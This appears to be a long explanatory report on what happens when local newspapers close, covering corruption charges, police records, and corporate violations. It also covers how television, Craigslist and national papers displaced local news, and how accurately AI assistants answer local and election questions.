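Matherly and Greenwood examined corruption more directly in *No News is Bad News*. They followed 90 federal court districts from 1996 to 2018, during which 65 major dailies closed. After a closure, the number of corruption charges per resident rose by 6.8% relative to other districts, the number of defendants by 6.0% and the number of cases by 7.3%. A district can cover a whole state, so most of these districts still had other papers.

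Charges are an imperfect measure of corruption because they depend on both how much occurs and how likely it is to be detected. Suppose officials in a district commit 100 corrupt acts and investigators uncover half of them, producing 50 cases. If a closure raises the number of acts to 120 and cuts the detection rate to 45%, there will be 54 cases. If the detection rate falls to 40%, there will be 48, fewer than before even though corruption has risen.

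Matherly and Greenwood argue that their estimates are therefore conservative, since hidden corruption would add to the rise. This is right unless detection improved. People who once took tips to the paper might now take them to the FBI, for example, which would increase cases without any more corruption. Prosecutors might have become more aggressive for unrelated reasons, but drug charges did not rise after closures. Sentences stayed about the same, so prosecutors do not seem to have turned to more trivial cases. Greenwood also notes, in George Mason University's *Are US news deserts hothouses of corruption* (2024), that more than 90% of federal charges end in conviction.

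The list of offences is broad and includes fraud, embezzlement and bribery, all of which people outside public office can also commit. Matherly and Greenwood obtained similar results with another list, taken from earlier research.

The timing of the charges is harder to explain. In about 1,400 cases with usable documents, charges came an average of roughly nine years after the illegal activity began. Yet charges had already risen significantly two years after a closure, so many of the early cases probably involved schemes that began while the paper was still open. The estimated increase later grew to between 12% and 20% after nine years or more, which fits better with new crimes, although these later estimates are based on fewer districts.

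Matherly and Greenwood also could not establish why charges rose. They found no support for the idea that more dishonest people ran for office, or that the papers had been catching the criminals. They suggest that officials overestimate how often reporters uncover corruption and take more risks after the paper closes. If so, a newspaper may deter some crimes it would never have found, but the evidence for this is limited.

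In the same study, Matherly and Greenwood also looked at Brazil, where 65 dailies closed between 2011 and 2021. They used a government register of companies and people punished for corrupt dealings with officials, and found that cases rose by about 13% in states that lost a daily. The result was based on only 297 yearly observations and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that the American result isn't peculiar to how US prosecutors work.

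### Did online news make up for the loss?

Matherly and Greenwood checked whether charges fell when online outlets arrived. They tracked 352 websites, according to George Mason University, and looked separately at nonprofit newsrooms, high-quality digital sites, low-quality sites that imitate local papers, and Patch, a network of community news sites. None had a statistically significant relationship with charges, and accounting for the sites barely changed the estimated effect of a newspaper closure.

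That result is weaker than it sounds because the estimate is imprecise. Charges were about 5.6% lower where a nonprofit newsroom had opened, which would offset most of the effect of a closure, but the estimate is consistent with both no effect and a substantial benefit. The low-quality sites are less promising because they mostly repackage press releases and articles from elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues compared states by internet use. After a closure, interest rates rose by 6.6 basis points in states where more people were online and by 9.0 in states where fewer were, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison measures internet access, which is of little help if nobody has posted local reporting. An AI assistant has the same limitation, although neither study includes data from when people used one.

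### Members of Congress

Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, looked at how well newspaper markets fit congressional districts instead of relying on closures. A newspaper that sells nearly all its copies in one district has good reason to cover that district's representative. When a newspaper's readers are spread over five districts, each representative matters to only some of them and is likely to get less space. District boundaries have little to do with whether a newspaper is profitable, so local economic decline is less likely to distort the comparison.

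According to Matherly and Greenwood's summary of the finding, representatives who got less coverage did less to advocate for their constituents. Gao and colleagues add that areas with less coverage received less federal money. This harm differs from corruption because the representative may be honest but put less effort into the district, and the money the district misses may go elsewhere in the country.

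### Companies

Local papers also watch employers, though they have reason to go easy on those that buy advertising. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter studied 33 outright closures of dailies, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other sites belonging to listed companies. They report that violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% over the next three years.

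Those percentages come from a logarithmic scale. Most sites had no violation in most years, so Heese and colleagues added one to every count and every penalty before taking logarithms. One typical fine of $15,000 then raises a site's logged penalties from 0 to 9.6 and its logged violations from 0 to 0.7. If a closure made one such fine 1.6 percentage points more likely in a given year, that would produce both published figures. Violations would rise by about a tenth, since the average site had 0.16 a year. The 15.2% figure would not mean that the total paid in fines rose by that much.

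As with corruption, the researchers could see only the violations that regulators caught. They found no significant change in workplace safety inspections after closures, so more frequent inspections probably don't explain the rise in violations. Toxic releases also increased by about 18% at 862 sites. Companies report these releases themselves, so the figure doesn't depend on inspectors. The increase in violations was concentrated in counties with few papers and at companies that local papers had covered most, as one would expect if the loss of coverage caused it.

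### Police records

The public judges police departments by crime figures that the departments themselves produce, and reporters have often been the ones to discover when those figures were manipulated. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Newspapers as Capable Guardians* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Ha, Khavis and Norris of US police records around 159 newspaper closures between 2002 and 2017. The study compared police agencies in counties that lost a paper with agencies in nearby counties that did not.

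*As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026) reports that after a newspaper closed, police classified more rape cases as "unfounded", meaning they concluded no crime had taken place. Officials also attributed more deaths to suicide and fewer to homicide. Overall crime and death rates did not change, which would be odd if the events themselves had shifted, so misreporting is a reasonable suspicion. But the statistics can't show whether any particular case was misclassified, and medical examiners and coroners also help police determine the cause of a death.

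Reduced coverage can affect police work even when no outlet closes. In *Who Watches the Watchmen*, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi studied what happened when Sinclair, a large US broadcasting group, bought local television stations. The stations covered less local crime, and police in the affected municipalities then solved a smaller share of violent crimes. The researchers think people thought less about crime as a result, which would have reduced the pressure on police to solve it.

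### Declining towns, closing dates and weekly papers

Some of the evidence does not fit the most obvious alternative explanation, economic decline. In the bond study, counties that lost a daily had slightly higher incomes and faster employment growth than other counties. Closures also did not predict later changes in local employment or wages. The comparisons with neighbouring counties make a regional slump unlikely as the cause, and the tests of heavily and lightly covered companies in the same county help rule out purely local trouble. These methods can't exclude every other explanation, such as a badly run county government that drives away both businesses and lenders.

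Because papers closed in different years, a simple difference-in-differences calculation sometimes uses a county that lost its paper in 2002 as the comparison for one that lost its paper in 2010. If the harm from the first closure is still growing, the calculation will understate the harm to the second county. Matherly and Greenwood found that 83% of their estimate came from comparisons with districts that had no closure. When they used a method designed to avoid the faulty comparisons, they found a larger increase in charges, 9.6%.

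Ha, Khavis and Norris also used a design meant to address this problem. Gao and colleagues finished their study before such corrections were common, but about three quarters of their bonds came from counties without a closure, which should limit the bias.

Most of the papers closing today are weeklies, and it is much less clear how far the results apply to them. The studies of bonds, corruption charges and companies all used dailies. Matherly and Greenwood chose major dailies because smaller papers rarely have the resources for investigations. Losing a weekly with one reporter might therefore make less difference. But that reporter may have been the only outsider who regularly attended council meetings, and the effects on bonds and companies were largest where there were few papers to begin with.

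## Did earlier new media replace the local news they displaced?

Earlier new media mostly did not replace the local news they displaced. After television reached American towns in the late 1940s and early 1950s, local papers printed about a tenth fewer local stories, and the early stations offered little local news. Half a century later, Craigslist took away much of newspapers' advertising, and the papers cut their political coverage. New media did more good where they brought people political news they had not been getting, as radio seems to have done in the 1930s.

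### Why one paper carries everything

A traditional local paper is a bundle, meaning several products that a seller offers together at one price. It combines original local reporting with national stories from a wire service such as the Associated Press, sport, weather and advertisements. Bundling raises revenue when readers disagree about which part they like best. Here is an invented example of what two readers would pay each month:

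| | Local news | National news | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| Bob | $4 | $8 | $12 |

If the paper sells the two parts separately, it can earn at most $8 from each, by charging one reader $8 or both readers $4, for a total of $16. If it sells only the bundle, it can charge both readers $12 and earn $24. If the local newsroom costs $10 and the wire stories cost almost nothing, the paper makes a profit of about $14 on the bundle.

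Then a television station offers national news free, and both readers like it as much as the paper's. Ann will now pay $8 for the paper and Bob $4, so the paper can earn no more than $8, which is less than its newsroom costs. Local news is still worth $12 to them together and nobody else offers it, but the paper can no longer afford to produce it.

*Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) turned this idea into a formal model. Some readers care more about local news and others about national news, but all value the newspaper's bundle of the two equally. A newspaper without competitors can charge everyone that full value, so it adds stories whenever they cost less than they are worth to readers. Once a national rival arrives, readers who prefer national news can leave, and the newspaper has to hold down its price to keep them. In a simple case of the model, where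 the rival offers about as much news as the newspaper and advertisers pay no extra for a larger audience, the newspaper adds stories only if they cost less than four ninths of their value to readers. This applies to local stories too, although the rival has none.

Economic theory can also predict the opposite, and both outcomes have happened. A paper that can't compete on national news might specialise in local news, where it has no rival.

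### Television and the local paper

In most places, early television competed with local news but carried only national programming, because stations could seldom afford to film local events. It reached large, rich cities first, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. A licensing freeze allows a fairer comparison. In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses US broadcasters, stopped issuing new licences because stations were interfering with each other's signals. It expected the freeze to last six months, but the freeze lasted until April 1952. As a result, some mid-sized cities got television years before similar cities slightly behind them in the queue for licences.

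Angelucci and colleagues compared 1,291 newspapers in places that got television shortly before or after the freeze. Television cut newspaper circulation by 3.1% and subscription prices by 3.3%. Evening papers, which made up about 80% of dailies, lost readers, while morning papers' circulation barely changed, possibly because few stations broadcast before noon. Evening papers also sold 3.9% less national advertising, but their local advertising held up because television carried little of it yet.

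The researchers then counted the stories in four issues a year of 102 evening papers. After television arrived, the average issue had about eight fewer stories. Six of those were original local stories, which fell by 10.1%. The number of national wire stories fell by about 6%, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero or as large as the local one. The evidence that papers cut local reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cut it more deeply than other news. Papers would have a financial reason to cut local stories more, because a local story takes up a reporter's time, whereas wire services charge a flat fee, so leaving out a wire story saves no money.

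In percentage terms, local stories fell about three times as much as circulation. People who kept buying the paper, including those who never owned a television, also got less local news.

After television arrived, voting in congressional races became more like voting for president, as it did decades later in counties whose newspapers had closed. In the median county, the Democratic vote share differed by 6.8 percentage points between the House and presidential races. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that television narrowed this gap by about two points in a county it covered completely.

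### Which elections television covered

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, estimated that midterm turnout also fell, by about 0.2 percentage points for every year that a county had television. In presidential years the decline was a third as fast and could have been due to chance. On these estimates, television explains half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s and a quarter of the fall in presidential years.

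Part of the raw difference between counties had other causes. The estimated overall effect was three times as large before Gentzkow adjusted for population, income, earlier turnout and other local characteristics. A decline remained after these adjustments, and it also appeared when he compared counties only within the least urban third or only within the least populous third.

There is some direct evidence that people knew less. In a 1952 survey, respondents in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Midterm turnout also fell further where one station's area took in many congressional districts. Such a station had to split the same half hour among more races. However, the number of districts made no clear difference to what survey respondents knew, and turnout may have fallen partly because people watched comedies instead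 of following any news.

The long newspaper record compiled by Gentzkow and colleagues also suggests that broadcasting was a poor substitute for coverage of a contest that mattered to only a fraction of the audience. After radio and television arrived, newspapers' effect on presidential turnout shrank, while their effect on congressional turnout remained similar.

### The *New York Times* moves in

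A national newspaper is a closer substitute for a local one than television is. Between 1996 and 2000, the *New York Times* introduced or expanded home delivery in more than 100 US cities. *The New York Times and the Market for Local Newspapers* (George and Waldfogel, 2006) examines what happened to about 600 local and regional papers. Sales figures don't record who bought each copy, so the study separates zip codes where at least 45% of residents had a college degree from the rest.

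George and Waldfogel compared metropolitan areas where about one person in 100 bought the *New York Times* with areas where about one in 10,000 did. Where the *Times* sold more, local papers sold 16% fewer copies per person in highly educated zip codes and 7% more in the others. George and Waldfogel suggest that the local papers lost some educated readers and then changed to suit the people who remained.

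The 16% figure comes from comparing different cities in 1996, which may have differed in other ways. It also implies that each copy of the *Times* displaced about 2.2 local papers in the educated areas, so people who never bought the *Times* must have dropped the local paper too. When the researchers followed the same cities over time, local sales in educated areas still fell relative to sales elsewhere, but the estimates were less certain.

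Local papers appear to have responded by specialising in local news. As *Times* sales grew, the largest local paper assigned more of its reporters and editors to local news and fewer to national and foreign news. Across the same range of *Times* sales, the local share of staff would rise by 16 percentage points from an average of 18%, which is implausibly large. A paper can also raise this share by cutting foreign staff, so the study does not show that papers wrote more local stories.

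Television took both readers and national advertising from local papers, while the *Times* changed who read them without reducing their total sales. A paper that keeps most of its income can afford to concentrate on local news when a national rival arrives.

### Craigslist took the money

Craigslist, by contrast, competed with newspapers for classified advertising but carried no news. In 2000, US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising, 40% of it from classifieds, and $11 billion from selling copies. So about a third of the income that paid for reporting came from people selling cars, letting flats and looking for staff, who could advertise on Craigslist mostly for free.

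Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, followed more than 1,500 dailies as Craigslist spread between 1995 and 2009. They compared papers before and after Craigslist arrived, and papers that had employed a classified advertising manager with papers that hadn't. An industry yearbook listed an average of 21 jobs per paper, mainly managers and editors. That number fell by 6% on average after Craigslist arrived, and by about 14% at the papers with a classified manager. These papers cut editors whose titles mentioned politics, government or the city, but the number of sports and entertainment editors did not change significantly.

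Political coverage then declined, though the size of the decline is uncertain. In the 2021 draft, papers that relied on classifieds ran about 30% fewer articles naming their state's congressional candidates and representatives, while coverage of national party leaders did not clearly change. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, reports later figures from the same project, which show a 12% fall in mentions of local congressional candidates and similar falls for other local, state and national politicians. The later figures support a general decline in political news, but not the idea that national coverage was unaffected.

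Circulation fell by about 4% at the papers that had relied on classifieds. In surveys, the decline came from people likely to read the news section, and interest in classifieds made no difference. The researchers found no sign that people replaced the lost reading with online news, national papers, radio or television.

Turnout did not change significantly in House or presidential elections, but people split their tickets less. In the study, published in 2025, Djourelova and colleagues also reported that more ideologically extreme candidates entered congressional races and did well. One would expect this in primaries, because party labels can't help a voter choose between two Republicans, and coverage fell most before primaries, according to Butts.

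Craigslist may have affected turnout differently from television because television gave people something else to do in the evening, while Craigslist only made the paper thinner. But the Craigslist study didn't measure turnout in council or school board elections, which depend more on local coverage.

In their bond research, Gao and colleagues used Craigslist to predict newspaper closures, but Djourelova and colleagues found that Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of papers in a county. Both could be right, because the two studies looked at different counties and counted closures differently. Still, Djourelova and colleagues' finding makes it more likely that Craigslist raised borrowing costs partly by weakening papers that stayed open.

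### When a new medium helped

Radio reached most American homes before television did, and it seems to have had the opposite effect on voting. Gentzkow cites research by David Strömberg, which found that the spread of radio during the New Deal raised turnout in elections for governor. Gentzkow suggests several reasons for the difference. People can listen to the radio while they read, and newspaper circulation did not fall sharply when radio arrived. Radio also carried more politics than early television, and may have brought news to rural areas that previously had very little. These explanations are plausible, but Gentzkow did not test them.

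Spanish-language television news had a similar advantage, because its viewers had few good alternatives. A national channel can sometimes mobilise voters too. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found evidence that the arrival of Fox News on cable raised turnout. A partisan channel may give people a reason to vote without informing them about local politics.

The internet has had mixed effects on political participation. Angelucci and colleagues cite studies of Germany and the United Kingdom in which it lowered turnout by drawing people away from media with more news. German newspaper readers made a similar shift when they moved to *Bild* after closures. In Italy, Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found that broadband at first lowered turnout in parliamentary elections. The effect reversed after 2008, when protest groups that had organised online formed a new party, the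 Five Star Movement. In Africa, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phones helped people to mobilise during economic downturns. In both Italy and Africa, the new technology made it easier for people with a grievance to find each other, which a newspaper does only incidentally.

Brazil provides the best example of a medium helping to hold officials to account. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited their use of federal money and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption, and punished them more severely where there was a local radio station. The auditors had done the original reporting, which radio then broadcast. The American websites that failed to offset the rise in corruption charges had no similar source of new facts.

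### How AI assistants compare

Like television, an AI assistant can replace parts of the newspaper bundle, such as the weather, the football score and a summary of the president's speech, which were all reasons to buy a paper. Other websites replaced most of these parts long ago, along with the classifieds. An assistant therefore has less left to replace than television had, but the papers it competes with also have less income from other sources to pay for reporting.

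The first readers to switch from local papers to chatbots may be good customers. The readers who left local papers for the *New York Times* were educated, and the people who now use chatbots for news are disproportionately those who follow the news most. They are few, but if they cancel their subscriptions, a local paper could lose more than it would from the same number of typical readers.

An assistant also separates the parts of the bundle more completely than television did. Someone watching a newscast sits through items they didn't choose, while someone who asks an assistant for the football score gets only the score. Gregory Martin, one of the researchers on the Craigslist study, told Butts that most people don't seek out political news, and used to come across it because it was "bundled together with the things that you did care about".

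The greatest difference is that an assistant can retrieve and summarise the local reporting itself. Neither 1950s television nor Craigslist gave people the paper's account of the council meeting, so a reader who wanted it still had to buy the paper. In the example above, television reduced what Ann and Bob would pay for national news but not what they would pay for local news. An assistant could reduce both, and it may also send fewer readers to the paper's website. Specialising in local news, which seems to have helped papers compete against the *Times*, would then protect them less.

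In other ways an assistant is better placed than television was. A station with ten congressional districts in its area has to decide which races get airtime, and most viewers don't care about any given race. An assistant has no airtime to ration, so it can answer a question about the smallest school board as readily as one about the presidency, if someone has published the answer. The nearest precedent is radio in Brazil, where cheap broadcasts influenced voters because auditors had already examined government accounts.

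Television stations eventually hired reporters and produced their own local news, as the Spanish-language stations did in the 1990s. This was possible because a station can send a camera crew to a council meeting. An AI assistant can only draw on what other people have recorded, so a company that wanted better answers about a town without a newsroom would have to pay someone to report from it.

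## How well do AI assistants answer questions about a particular town?

AI assistants do well on local questions when a public body has posted the answer, such as the deadline for registering to vote. They are less reliable at listing candidates. ChatGPT seldom relies on local newspapers, even in places that still have them. Companies change their assistants so often that year-old test results may no longer hold.

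### Where the answers come from

In October 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette reported a test by Searchable, a company that sells services to help businesses appear in AI answers (Waugh, 2026, *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*). Searchable asked five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google Search's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, events and where to find local news.

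Those numbers multiply to 10,000 prompts, but Searchable reports 30,000, so it may have asked each question three times. The 244,725 citations it collected fit that explanation, since they average about eight per answer for 30,000 prompts and an unlikely 24 for 10,000.

ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of the questions and local news for 0.9%. But the study also reports that ChatGPT cited local papers 21.2% of the time and national papers 18.8%. The 0.9% and the 21.2% can't be shares of the same total. The 0.9% may be the share of questions for which local news was the main source, and the 21.2% the share of answers that cited a local paper at all. Or the 21.2% may be local papers' share of news citations only, in which case they appeared less often than the figure suggests.

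When asked about particular towns, ChatGPT used local papers barely more than national ones. Only one local title, *Wales Online*, was among its 20 most-cited news sources, and it ranked 18th. However, such a ranking favours national papers, because ChatGPT can cite a national paper for all 100 places but a town's weekly for only one.

Police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime and presumably supplied 57.8% of the citations (the figure is given as a share of answers). This is a concern because the study of US police records suggests that police figures may become less trustworthy once a local paper closes, and an assistant that summarised them would repeat any misreporting.

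Searchable sells advice about AI visibility, so it benefits if assistants prefer organisations' own websites to newspapers. ChatGPT's preference for official pages may also be recent. Searchable tracks which sites ChatGPT cites when people ask about brands, and it compared the first week of August 2026 with August 9 to 13. The share of citations going to gov.uk, the British government's site, grew by a factor of 1.6, while editorial sites' share fell by 60%. Those questions were about brands rather than towns, but such a large shift within two weeks shows how quickly the October figures could go out of date.

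Assistants also differ in which news sources they use. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* describes a test of questions about UK news in which ChatGPT and Gemini never used the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of responses and Perplexity in 36%. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers. OpenAI responded that it has partnerships with leading UK publishers and respects publishers' choices. Business deals and publishers' decisions to block an assistant may therefore affect which outlets it cites.

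### What an official source leaves out

For many questions, an official source is the best one. The council sets the rubbish collection schedule, so its own page is more reliable than a newspaper's summary. Similarly, an assistant can help someone with a parking permit just as well without the local paper. Many of the questions people ask are practical ones like these. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined conversations about politics and public institutions, and found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for.

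The choice of source matters more when the question is whether the council did its job well. Suppose a council hires a company, Firm A, to collect the rubbish. Here is what four invented sources might contain:

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| Council's decision notice | The council has awarded Firm A a seven-year contract worth £21 million, starting in April. |
| Firm A's press release | The firm is proud to serve the town and will bring in electric lorries. |
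| Local newspaper | The price has gone up from £2.4 million a year to £3 million. Two other bidders withdrew after the council changed the terms, and one says the new terms favoured Firm A. A neighbouring council fined Firm A last year for missed collections. |
| Partisan site posing as a newspaper | The press release, under a headline blaming the party in power for higher bills. |

Everything in the council's notice is true, and it fully answers the question of who will collect the rubbish. But if a resident asks whether the council got a good deal, an answer based on the notice would leave out the 25% price rise, the withdrawn bids and the fine.

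An assistant could find some of this without the newspaper. The old price may be in an earlier notice, and the fine may be in the neighbouring council's minutes. But an assistant asked about one town's contract has little reason to search another town's records. The losing bidder's complaint is public only because a reporter phoned the firm.

If the paper covered the contract but the assistant relied on the council's notice, the assistant failed to use reporting that already existed. Searchable's results suggest that ChatGPT often does this in towns that still have a paper. OpenAI could correct that by changing how ChatGPT chooses its sources, at least where the paper lets ChatGPT read its stories. That would be much cheaper than hiring reporters, but it wouldn't help a town without a paper.

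### Sites that pose as local newspapers

In the United States, both Republican and Democratic groups have run websites that look like local newspapers. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre, described Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 such sites that claims to fill the gap left by shrinking newsrooms. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites, with names such as the *Milwaukee Metro Times*, that mixed local sports items with stories slanted towards Democratic candidates.

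AI assistants now cite partisan sites that pose as local news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of seven chatbots in September 2026, before the US midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard's researchers wrote in Politico magazine that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

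NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits when people worry about this problem. A citation also doesn't prove that an answer was slanted, since an assistant might take only a candidate's age from a partisan site. But readers who see a newspaper's name beside a claim may trust the claim more than they would if they knew who paid for the site.

An assistant can find these sites more easily where there is little other reporting. Suppose one of them has published five pages about a race, and genuine newsrooms have published 200. An assistant that opened ten of the 205 pages at random would miss all five partisan ones more than 75% of the time. If genuine newsrooms had published only five pages, the assistant would open all ten, including the five partisan ones. Search engines rank pages instead of choosing at random, which can push unreliable sites down the list, but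 they can rank only the pages that exist. The partisan sites' publishers also have no reason to charge for their stories or keep AI companies out, because they want their message to spread.

Assistants do better when there is plenty of other material. In August 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled claims from foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often, although the two had to meet different standards. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or accepted a question's false premise. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page offered only false information. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did.

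Journalists around the world write about wars and foreign governments, so an assistant can often find an article that contradicts a false claim about them. It is much less likely to find an article that contradicts a false claim against a county commissioner. Similarly, chatbots often make mistakes about breaking news when little information is available online, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

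### Tests on state and regional elections

Recent tests of election questions have found error rates from zero to more than a third. *AI and Elections* (2026), from the American elections organisation States United, found the lowest rate. It asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews common questions about how to register, where to vote, who was running and how officials count the results. The first round, covering six states in September and October 2025, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. A second round, covering three of those states in January and February 2026, found no errors in 402 answers.

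At least 79 of the 402 responses could not have contained an error because they were bare lists of links, which Google began to return for many election questions in February. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers and its error rate also fell to zero, so the improvement was probably real.

An accurate answer can still leave a voter badly informed if it is incomplete. When testers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers left out at least one declared candidate. The same was true of 35.7% of its answers about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state. Most of the omissions in the governor's races involved Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more. For these questions ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, and the two assistants almost never linked to the state's election site. A school board race may have no Wikipedia page,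 so answers about it could well be worse.

States United wants assistants to send voters to official websites more often. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of its answers, although the figure rose to 88.2% for questions about polling places, which usually require the state's address lookup tool. This goal is compatible with newspapers' complaint that assistants rely too heavily on government sources, because the state is the best authority on the registration deadline it sets but a poor judge of its own performance.

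Assistants made far more mistakes in Scotland. On March 27, 2026, before the Scottish Parliament election, the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. It asked each service 75 questions about three constituencies, according to Chambers, in *A Scottish Post*. Among other mistakes, assistants gave the wrong election date, gave wrong information about voter identification, and invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal, according to the trade website Local Government Lawyer.

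One account of the Scottish test says about a third of the answers contained a factual error, while *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* says an average of 44.4% were at least partly wrong. It also gives rates of 46.2% for ChatGPT and only 9% for Grok, so the choice of assistant mattered a great deal. The test took place on a single day, and one of the five services, Replika, is mainly for companionship. An invented scandal can still do particular damage in a place with no reporter to check it.

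BBC Wales tested six chatbots days before the Welsh Senedd election on May 7 and found inaccurate and confusing answers, according to CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026).

The same month, Forum AI, a company run by Meta's former head of news partnerships, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure is hard to interpret because it groups questionable sources with false statements. The Star reports that the company found hidden errors were most likely in the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations.

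These tests probably gave different results partly because they covered different subjects. A registration deadline usually applies to a whole state and appears on an official page, while the answer to a question about one Scottish constituency may depend on a fact that few websites record. This pattern is consistent with assistants doing worse on subjects people have written less about. But the tests also used different assistants and standards of accuracy. A better test would compare answers to the same questions about similar towns with and without a newspaper.

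AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, ran early tests of this kind around Swiss and German elections in 2023 and German state elections in 2024. In August 2024, Marsh concluded in *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* that chatbots had improved in some respects but were still unsuitable as a source of political information. The systems in that test included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than newer models, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

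### Do people learn from the answers?

People seem to learn about as much from a chatbot as from a web search, at least on national issues. In the most detailed comparison, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 1,147 UK residents how much they agreed with true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

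Both groups became more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. In the statistical model, doing research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The plausible range for that difference ran from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots, so a large difference is unlikely, but one of up to half the gain from doing research is possible. People using chatbots finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those using search.

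In another experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed some chatbots to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for one side. These instructions made no measurable difference to what people believed. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* cautions that later models may behave differently.

Taylor and Richey reached a similar conclusion in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, in one experiment about crime rates and another about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but about as much as Google users.

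These results are weak evidence about local questions. The chatbots in the British study did not search the web, and did not need to, because models learn a great deal about immigration and climate change from their training data. They may learn nothing about a planning dispute in a town of 8,000 people. A search engine might not help much either, so chatbots and search could perform equally poorly on local questions.

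A chatbot may help more when somebody has already collected the local facts. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that drew on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 election. They randomly assigned voters to use either the chatbot or the ordinary digital guide to answer questions about ballot measures. Both groups had the same official facts, so any difference should come from how people got the information. Ash and colleagues focused on three ballot measures, surveyed participants three times, and report gains for people who had the chatbot.

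Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. It tested an AI guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. Compared with people who used whatever source they preferred, those with the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party and a closer match between their policy views and their chosen candidates. The stronger intention may not mean higher turnout, because people often say they will vote and then don't.

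In both American experiments, somebody had gathered the facts before the chatbot delivered them. Small newsrooms have tried something similar with their own archives. *Why we built an audience-focused research project to test AI chatbots*, from the Center for Innovation and Sustainability in Local Media, describes a 45-day trial in which four news organisations in the southeastern United States each had a chatbot that could use only material the newsroom provided.

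The four chatbots received 185 queries, about one each per day. Around a third of conversations ended with the chatbot replying that it had no answer, which was better than inventing one but still frustrated users. Chatbots that could not update automatically often failed on questions about the latest news, and small newsrooms struggled to keep them current. The chatbots did better with narrow tasks, such as explaining how to subscribe. The trial had too few queries to show much about how accurate such chatbots could be, but it suggests that a paper can't expect readers to use a chatbot just because it offers one.

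### What people would use otherwise

For a resident without a local paper, the fair comparison is between an assistant and whatever that person would otherwise use, such as television, social media or a neighbour, because there is no reporter's story to read instead.

*The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) covers local news habits in the Chicago area, which is far from a news desert. Of the 1,223 adults surveyed, 54% follow local news daily and 85% at least weekly. About two thirds often use a smartphone to do so, compared with 47% who use television and 12% who read print. Television use had fallen from 52% in 2024, and radio use from 34% to 25%. Respondents also distrusted AI in journalism, even for summarising the news, but Medill asked about newsrooms' use of AI, not about people's own questions to a chatbot.

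The Chicago area, which Edgerly and Franklin call a microcosm of the country, may be typical in its shift to smartphones. But people in a news desert have far less local news to read on their phones, and regional television gives little airtime to any one county.

Few American voters expect to rely on chatbots when choosing candidates. caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. It asked which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates:

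| Source | Very or somewhat likely to use |
|---|---|
| News articles | 68% |
| Friends, family or colleagues | 62% |
| Candidates' websites | 57% |
| Social media | 53% |
| AI chatbot | 15% |

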